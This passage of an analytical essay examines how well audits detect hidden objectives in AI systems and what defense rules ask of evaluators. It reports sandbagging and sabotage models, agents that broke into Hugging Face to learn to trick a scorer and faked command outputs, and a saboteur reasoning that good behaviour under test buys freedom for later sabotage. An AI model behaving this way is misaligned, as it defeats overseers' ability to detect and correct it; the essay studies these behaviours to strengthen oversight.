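How a model acquired its behavior mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Direct questions would have been almost useless after that training. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, it reduced the share of test prompts that drew a confession from about 51 percent to about 2 percent in models that had learned from documents.

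Informative tools often failed to improve the agent's conclusions, much as explanations often fail to improve people's decisions. Petri's summaries described one model's steadily growing enthusiasm, which was the planted behavior, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads.

### How often audits accuse a sound model

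Every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior, and the agent faces no penalty for wrong guesses, so the success rates don't measure how often an audit would wrongly flag a model that has no such behavior. Two other exercises included models with no hidden behavior to find.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tried to fool a second team of investigators. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test, which a system might do to hide a dangerous skill. Two of the five models sandbagged and three were benign. The first team also gave models harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

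The investigators spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes, which are simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, catching one of the two sandbaggers but missing the other and accusing all three benign models. Five models are too few to establish general error rates, but if these rates held, an accusation would halve the odds that a model was sandbagging, because investigators would accuse half the sandbaggers and every benign model.

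In a further 80 person-hours, the investigators could also train the models. Training on one correct example of how to answer a test question restored a sandbagging model's full performance. But the same training sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Two of the investigators' five final classifications were correct. The training was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it, since a developer can apply it without knowing whether a model is sandbagging.

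The other exercise went much better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They used three models trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of the models' behavior in invented situations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the models, and he got all five right. He put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97 percent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 percent for both benign models.

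Without the researcher, the agent's reports and scores exposed only one of the three. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but the evidence was lost in averages over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed minor misbehavior. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

These saboteurs were easier to catch than Taylor's sandbaggers because nobody had trained them to avoid detection. The result is good evidence that Anthropic's audit would detect a model that sabotages openly, but little evidence about whether it would detect one that hides its sabotage.

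### Inferring a motive from records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had planted this behavior, so investigators had no known motive to check their conclusions against. OpenAI let three investigators work at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

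An early press account, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the attack seemed "primarily motivated" by the goal of learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating.

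The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, says in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that learning how to trick the scorer was the most common reason the agents gave for joining in. Some gave other reasons, such as finding solutions to particular tasks or obtaining credentials.

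This evidence depends on how far a model's stated reasoning can be believed, but the circumstances support the same conclusion. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers to all their tasks. Many were also confident that their own task had no legitimate solution, and a fault in the test had made some tasks impossible. If the agents had been pursuing only the answers, they would have had little reason to break in anywhere. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer and to reject it if they had cheated. They were wrong, so someone who knew only how the scorer worked would have found the attack hard to explain.

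METR is cautious about its conclusion. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and METR can't rule out that they were deceptive. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained command outputs that the attacking agents had faked, although every case the investigators found was a small test.

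The investigators also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. They therefore couldn't run a distinguishing test.

Without such a test, the records are consistent with several learned objectives. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each pursued only its own score. But some of these agents had reasoned that they could no longer succeed themselves, and another agent abandoned a risky experiment to protect its result. The agents that took the risk may also have been following other agents' requests, since an OpenAI researcher noted that their training had included collaboration in certain cases. METR had called for investigations that would trace such motives back to training, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded this. The investigation identified a probable reason for one attack, but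 not what these models would pursue elsewhere.

### Models that recognize a test

Most audits put a model in invented situations and assume that it would behave the same way in real ones, which can be wrong. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests the company developed with Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems. In these tests, several companies' models showed behavior consistent with scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda.

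OpenAI and Apollo then tried training meant to reduce such behavior. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, deceptive behavior fell from around 13 percent to 0.4 percent. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself reduced the scheming. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the models don't think they are being tested.

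One of Treutlein's saboteurs shows how this could mislead an auditor. In an invented scenario, an employee ordered it to release another AI model without authorization. It reasoned that if it was being tested, refusing would build trust and give it more freedom for real sabotage later. It then checked the employee's claim to emergency authority, found that no such authority existed, and refused. The auditor could read this reasoning, but to anyone who saw only the refusal, the model would have appeared to be following company policy.

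An aircraft's network could behave differently in tests without recognizing that it is being tested. If simulated dust looks slightly different from real dust, the network may respond to the difference, and then a test with a simulated convoy on a dirt track won't show how the network would behave with a real convoy.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. An audit would find such an objective 58 percent of the time, the best rate in AuditBench, and would never accuse a sound model. If the audit finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives:

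P(hidden objective | nothing found) = (0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9 × 1) = 4.5%

At the 22.2 percent average success rate for the hardest models, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 10 percent to 8 percent. If the model recognizes the audit and behaves well throughout, the chance stays at 10 percent. Repeating the same audit may add little, because the tool will probably miss the same things again. Using a different tool is a better use of the time. In AuditBench, Petri's transcripts gave a lower success rate than chat overall but exposed models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat.

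It is also unclear which detection rate applies to a real model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting a behavior changes a small, readable part of a network, so an objective that arises gradually in ordinary training may be harder to find. But Taylor and colleagues think their sandbagging models may have been harder to detect than models that learn to sandbag by accident, because people had trained theirs to fool investigators. Settling the matter would require a set of models that acquired their objectives naturally and a record of what those objectives are, which nobody has.

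### Hours for the evaluator, seconds for the operator

| Who investigated | Access | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four teams | The model and, for three teams, a sample of its training data | 90 minutes for one researcher on the fastest team | Three teams found the objective |
| Taylor and colleagues | The model's internal activity, then permission to train it | 160 person-hours, then 80 | One, then two, of five models classified correctly |
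| Treutlein and colleagues | About 2,100 transcripts from an automated agent | Two hours for one researcher | All five models classified correctly |
| METR | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files | Six days for three people | A probable motive for one attack |
| An operator | The system's outputs and its explanations of them | Often seconds | |

The shortest times do not include a lot of the preparation. Someone had to train the sparse autoencoder before a researcher could use it to win in 90 minutes, and Treutlein's auditor read transcripts from a tool that other people had built. All four investigations also relied on people who knew how language models go wrong.

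These methods would only partly transfer to the convoy aircraft. An evaluator can't ask its network about its character or write the start of an answer for it, and its training data contain no documents that describe its objective. But the evaluator could search the records of its simulated flights for any in which the designated convoy was not the largest group of vehicles. Finding none would give reason to suspect, before the aircraft ever flew, that the network had learned to pursue the largest group instead of the designated convoy. With access to the network, the evaluator could also look for a feature that tracks the size of a group, switch it off and see whether the aircraft still turned. None of the exercises tested this on a network that steers a vehicle, and defense evaluators may not get such access from contractors.

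An operator who works with a language model is in a somewhat better position, because an agent using only ordinary chat found the planted behavior in about a third of AuditBench's runs. But that agent's only task was to look for faults, and it could ask the model anything, whereas an intelligence analyst asks about the case at hand. If the model had the planted preference for Russia's interests, its answer on one policy dispute might look like a defensible judgment. To notice the slant, someone would have to ask the model about many similar disputes, change which country stood to gain and compare the answers, and an analyst with a report due has no reason to do that.

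## What do defense rules and programs now ask of operators and of evaluators?

Testers need an assignment, time and access to check a model for slant or an aircraft for a wrong objective. Defense rules assign this job only in broad terms. They require people to understand AI systems, testers to test them, and a human to remain responsible for the use of force. Since 2025, researchers working for the US defense department have been more specific. Some have described how a program could document its reasons for relying on a system, and DARPA now lists among the problems it wants solved that systems can learn goals different from the ones people intended.

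### Rules that require understanding

The US Department of Defense's 2020 AI principles include traceability, which requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of an AI system, including how it was developed and how it operates. Traceability also requires methods, data sources and documentation that auditors can examine. NATO's 2021 principle of explainability and traceability requires AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, with checks by NATO or its member states. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, implements a principle that the relevant people must appropriately understand a system and its outputs, and that designers must include ways to make this possible.

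The word "appropriate" allows many interpretations in all three. A program could give the crew of the convoy aircraft a heat map, or give an evaluator the AI system's training records, and claim in either case that the relevant people understood the system. Only the evaluator would have a chance of discovering that the designated convoy was the largest group of vehicles in every simulation.

Directive 3000.09, the department's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, divides the work more clearly. Designers must build the weapon so that the people in charge of it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Associated Press, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Trained operators must have an interface they can easily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.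 Testers must show under realistic conditions that the weapon works as expected against an adapting enemy and that its engagements stay consistent with what the commander and operators intend.

The directive therefore has testers check intent before anyone uses the weapon. But a weapon can pass these tests while pursuing an unintended objective, if that objective leads to the same behavior as the intended one in every test. The directive also applies only to weapons, so it would not cover the convoy aircraft, which only watches the road, unless someone armed it.

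### A push for speed in 2026

The department's AI strategy of January 2026 made fast adoption the priority and called for contracts that permit any lawful use of the AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, went further by directing national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment and make the most advanced commercial models broadly available "without delay".

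Assurance is one of the memorandum's four pillars, along with adoption, adaptation and accountability. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, summarizes the pillar as requiring agencies to ensure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to protect them from unauthorized interference. This list brings back control, which DeepMind's 2018 scheme had included in assurance, but omits ease of understanding. Under the same pillar, contracts must prevent vendors from disabling or degrading capabilities that missions depend on (Small Wars Journal, 2026). That requirement is useful to commanders, but it has no bearing on what an AI system is pursuing.

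Small Wars Journal reports that the memorandum keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability but drops the requirement for several layers of review before deployment. Fewer people may therefore have to examine the evidence beforehand. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become contract requirements, so the amount of evidence suppliers provide may depend on individual contracts.

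The memorandum also replaced the previous administration's policy and its associated guidance. This alone doesn't withdraw the department's 2020 principles, because they are older than that policy. The president ordered an updated version of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, according to New Kerala's *Trump Signs Major AI Directive for US Military, Intelligence Security Framework* (2026). That made the update due by September 3, 2026, and it may change the 2023 requirements described above. There was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means in July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions rather than starting again.

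Operators' work may change too. In April 2026 the US military revised its unpublished doctrine on choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reporters who read the doctrine found that it describes humans as initiating actions now but envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But if such systems come into use, operators will be in much the same position as Patriot crews in automatic mode, who had to notice a mistake and stop it. More would then depend on what evaluators had established before deployment, and the White House has cut back reviews at that stage.

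### How an assurance case works

None of these rules explains how a program should show that a system deserves to be relied on. One way is an assurance case, which consists of a claim, an argument for it and the evidence behind the argument. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for building such cases for defense AI. Five of its seven authors work in the department's digital and AI office, but the framework is a nonbinding proposal.

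Every case in this framework has the same top-level claim, that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life, as long as it operates within its defined scope. Developers divide that claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. The system counts as assured once the relevant stakeholders are confident enough in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it. Unlike CSET's 2021 definition, this one doesn't require operators to find the system easy to understand.

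The process has three phases. For the convoy aircraft, they might go like this:

1. To prepare for assurance, the developers describe the mission, the system and the conditions in which crews will use it, including foreseeable misuse. They write down the claims and decide what evidence each one needs and who will review it.
2. To establish assurance, they test the aircraft, fix what they find, test it again and add the results to the case until the reviewers accept it.
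3. To maintain assurance, they monitor the aircraft in service, collect feedback from operators, and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when a new risk appears.

Kapusta and colleagues treat explainability as "a method to control some risks" because it can give users a chance to avoid certain accidents, and they add that failures are harder to diagnose without it. On this view an explanation is a safeguard, and a program that relies on a safeguard needs evidence that it works. That evidence would come from trials in which crews with the explanation stopped more of the aircraft's wrong turns than crews without it, and did not stop many more of its right ones. Explanations have often made people more likely to accept a system's mistakes, so nobody should assume that trials would show this benefit.

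The table shows how this might work for four claims about the aircraft.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What an operator's explanation contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Crews notice a wrong turn in time to correct it | Trials with trained crews, including turns that are wrong | It is part of what the trials test |
| The aircraft keeps the convoy in view on paved roads | Scored flights on such roads | Little, since the flights already show this |
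| The explanation matches what the network computes | Tests that alter the network or its input and check whether the explanation changes as it should | It is the thing in doubt, so it can't vouch for itself |
| The aircraft follows the designated convoy and not the largest group | Flights in which the two are different, training records and examination of the network | At most, a reason to run such flights |

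For the last claim, suppose an evaluator runs 300 simulated missions with a larger column of civilian trucks near the convoy, and the aircraft never follows the civilians. If it had a 1 percent chance of following them on each mission, the chance of seeing no failures would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent on missions like the simulated ones. Heat maps from 300 routine flights would not support that conclusion, even if they clearly highlighted the trucks.

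### What "defined scope" can hide

The top-level claim applies only within the system's defined scope. This limit is sensible because nobody can promise that a system will work everywhere, but it allows a system with the wrong objective to have a sound assurance case. If the scope is convoys on open desert roads with no other traffic, an aircraft that follows the largest group of vehicles will do what the commander wants, so the claim is true and the reviewers are right to accept it.

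The commander then has to keep the aircraft within that scope, and someone has to notice when a mission leaves it. This works if the documents list the right conditions. Developers would naturally list the terrain, weather and time of day, but they probably wouldn't list "no larger group of vehicles in view" unless they already suspected that group size mattered. A crew could then fly over a busy highway in clear weather, stay within the written scope, and still lose the convoy.

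Kapusta and colleagues leave each program to set an acceptable level of risk, choose its testing methods and decide who must do what. This flexibility lets their process fit around the department's existing reviews of safety, cybersecurity and legal compliance, and they want to spare developers from repeating tests for separate offices. But it also means that a program could complete every step without running any test that distinguishes between the objectives an AI system might be pursuing.

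The third phase lets operators help determine what the system is pursuing. If a crew reports that the aircraft failed to make a turn, the report can trigger a new assessment. One office would receive the reports from every crew, but someone there would still have to consider that the odd flights might have a common cause.

### AI Forge

DARPA returned to explanation with AI Forge, a research program it runs with the National Science Foundation and a government center for AI standards. The June 1 launch announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), lists three research areas: interpretability, control, and adversarial robustness, which is the ability to keep working under deliberate attack. University teams are to work on 15 challenges in these areas, with access to commercial developers' large models and computing power. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first request for information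 from universities.

The program's first report, DARPA's *AI Forge*, grew out of a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. Its stated aim for interpretability is to move beyond explanations in routine settings to "operational interpretability". DARPA uses the term for methods that help people anticipate failures and oversee a system, and whose effectiveness is measured on tests that resemble real missions.

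DARPA is much more critical of explanations than it was in 2016. It says that many current methods show only that a feature correlated with a decision, whereas the department needs to know which internal mechanism caused the decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress. DARPA also warns that producing explanations automatically could create "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much. It wants explanations to be checked continuously so that they don't become a means of deception. Researchers found the same problems in heat maps and in language models' written reasoning.

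In one challenge, DARPA asks how investigators could find the cause of a failure that develops over many steps, and support their account with tests, when they can't see inside the model. Another challenge concerns AI agents, whose goals, plans and memory change as they work. When a monitor detects that an agent has departed from what people intended, the tools should produce testable hypotheses about the cause, including whether it lies in a particular part of the training. This is close to the investigation of motives that METR had called for but could not carry out after the attack on Hugging Face.

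### Where AI Forge puts the question of goals

DARPA discusses wrong goals mostly under control rather than interpretability. It calls many AI failures "failures of intent" and gives two causes: a training objective that doesn't capture what people want, and goal misgeneralization, as in the agent that followed the wrong bot around the colored spheres.

Control addresses these failures mainly by limiting the damage. DARPA wants models that recognize when they are uncertain and ask for guidance, which would help if the convoy aircraft were unsure which trucks to follow. But a network that has learned to follow the largest group might have high confidence, since the largest group is easy to identify. DARPA also proposes sandboxes, which restrict an agent's actions on the assumption that its "learned goals diverge from operator intent". A sandbox for the aircraft might keep it inside a permitted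 area and stop it from firing. This would protect against an unknown objective even if every audit had failed, but the aircraft could still follow the wrong trucks within the permitted area.

The challenge in the report closest to an evaluator's work is predicting how agents will perform on missions. DARPA argues that existing tests don't do this well and that capable agents may learn to recognize them. It asks for testers to intervene by suddenly changing the conditions, as an evaluator would by making the convoy turn onto a dirt track, and for exercises that look for deception and "goal drift". The results would form part of an assurance case, together with evidence from interpretability, monitoring and containment.

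Even so, DARPA writes mostly about operators. It wants them to predict, explain and audit a model's behavior, analyze errors, assign accountability and trace an agent's decisions through a complex task. Most of that is work for an evaluator or investigator who has days to do it. DARPA may simply be using "operator" loosely, as the CSET briefs did, since it also asks for explanations suited to different roles and mentions officials who certify systems. But the choice of user affects what researchers build. A team designing for crews might never build a tool that takes three hours to trace a decision through a network, because a crew couldn't use it, even though it could be excellent for an evaluator.

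DARPA has since reorganized the challenges. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, which presents the program's second cycle, lists nine challenges instead of 15 and adds AI assurance as a fourth area. The new area concerns whether people can verify difficult AI results and justify continued trust in a system "for a particular mission ...". One of its two challenges is to verify scientific results that exceed human expertise, a subject that was under interpretability in June. The other is to maintain a defensible case for using a system over time, which resembles the June challenge on predicting performance, then under control, and the third phase of Kapusta's framework.

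In this version, assurance is a judgment about a system and a mission, and interpretability is a separate area that can supply evidence for that judgment. None of the nine titles mentions operators. However, this is only a list of titles, and in late October 2026 DARPA still described the program as having three areas and aiming for AI that is "understandable to its operators".

### Assurance through proof

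Another DARPA program, CLARA, tries to make a system's behavior provable from the start. Daigle (2026) reports in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* that CLARA will combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a computer uses logic to derive conclusions from stated rules. DARPA objects that developers now attach reasoning software to a language model or similar system as an extra, which leaves the whole system with weak assurance. CLARA's researchers are to integrate learning and reasoning closely, so that the system keeps the speed and flexibility of learning but people can verify its conclusions through proofs.

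Suppose the convoy aircraft had these two rules:

- If a group of vehicles is designated, follow it.
- If a group is not designated, never turn toward it.

A program could check every combination of inputs to these rules and prove that the aircraft never turns toward a group the system has classified as undesignated. The proof would cover all such cases, including those no tester thought of, which flight tests can never do. It would also be an explanation that an evaluator could check line by line.

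But the system still has to identify which vehicles in the camera image belong to the designated group. If a neural network does this and has learned to apply the label to the largest group, the aircraft will satisfy both rules while following the wrong trucks. The proof is still correct, because it covers what the system does with the label, not whether the label is right. Close integration might let researchers prove more about the learned part, but the proof would need a precise definition of the designated convoy in terms of camera images. Engineers use machine learning for images in large part because they lack such definitions.

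Proof would still narrow the evaluator's question from what the whole aircraft is pursuing to what one network has learned to classify as "designated". The evaluator could test that directly with images of large and small groups.

### What a buyer can inspect

Evaluators can do little of this if the developer doesn't give them access to the model. In 2025 the department announced contracts with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their systems on classified networks. The best-known dispute over such contracts, with Anthropic, has been about how the military may use the company's models, not what it may inspect.

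The department's instruction on software development, in effect since September 8, 2026, requires AI coding services approved for proprietary software to let designated authorities audit and monitor their use. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that programs must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. An investigator would need such records to trace a fault to the model that produced it. However, auditing how people use a service is different from examining the model behind it, and the instruction covers software development, not the networks that fly aircraft.

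Evaluators may not need full access to a model to do useful work. The three most effective tools in AuditBench didn't require looking inside the model, though an operator's chat window usually doesn't offer them. A buyer could ask in a contract for the access these tools need, and a developer could grant it without handing over the model's parameters. Access to training data would be harder to negotiate, and the only team that failed in Anthropic's first auditing exercise was the one without it.

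The government can also examine some models before release, but only if developers agree. A June 2 executive order calls for a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A House bill introduced on November 10 would make reviews compulsory and give the National Security Agency access to models and to information about their training and safety tests. Reviewers would look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A model with a hidden preference for another country's interests could pass that review, because reviewers would not be testing what the model tends to pursue.

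### A duty to report strange behavior

The developer usually knows more about a model than any buyer can find out, so Congress could require developers to share what they know. On September 29, 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would require this. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would cover companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they also spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years or use a model from a company that did.

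According to Vincent, covered companies would have to report past cases in which a model evaded safeguards, acted autonomously without prompting or behaved in other concerning ways. They would have to report new behavior of this kind within seven days of discovering that it is material, and incidents such as the theft of a model's parameters within 72 hours. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The deadlines follow those in a bill Gillibrand introduced in June. Defense One (2026) reports that the bill would also require the department to make clear who is accountable when it uses AI in high-consequence operations.

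None of this is law. In mid-October 2026 the Banks-Gillibrand bill was before the Senate Armed Services Committee, and if it passed, the department would still have 180 days to write the regulations.

The bill could give evaluators a suspicion to test, which is what they most often lack. If a developer reported that its model tended to follow instructions hidden in documents, an evaluator could check within a day whether the department's version did the same. But the seven days begin only when the company decides that a behavior is material, and a company that doesn't look for hidden objectives will have none to report. The sponsors' concerns also go beyond model behavior. In a letter to the defense secretary described in IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, Banks concentrated on spies and disloyal employees who might steal or tamper with models.

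The bill would probably not cover the convoy aircraft. A manufacturer that trained its own network and spent less than $1 billion on AI research would be exempt, even if its contract were large enough to meet the first test. The department would have to write any duty to report odd flights into the contract.

### Who can answer which question

The table lists the questions that rules, assurance cases and audits raise. The times are rough estimates, except for the seven days in the Senate bill.

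| Question | Who can answer it | Evidence needed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I accept this output? | The operator | Something to check it against, and a warning if the case is unusual | Seconds to minutes |
| Has the mission left the conditions in which the system was tested? | The operator and commander, if evaluators have listed the right conditions | A written scope and monitoring during the mission | Minutes |
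| Should we use the system on this mission? | The commander | An accepted assurance case whose scope covers the mission | Hours to days |
| Do the system's explanations match what it computes? | An evaluator who can alter the model or its inputs | Tests in which a faithful explanation would have to change | Days |
| What has the system learned to pursue? | An evaluator, preferably with training records and access to the model's internal activity | Tests in which the possible objectives lead to different actions | Hours to weeks, between missions |
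| Why did it act as it did? | An investigator | Stored records, the exact version of the model and permission to run it again | Days to months, after the event |
| Has the model behaved strangely elsewhere? | The developer | Its own tests and incident records | Seven days to report, if the Senate bill becomes law |
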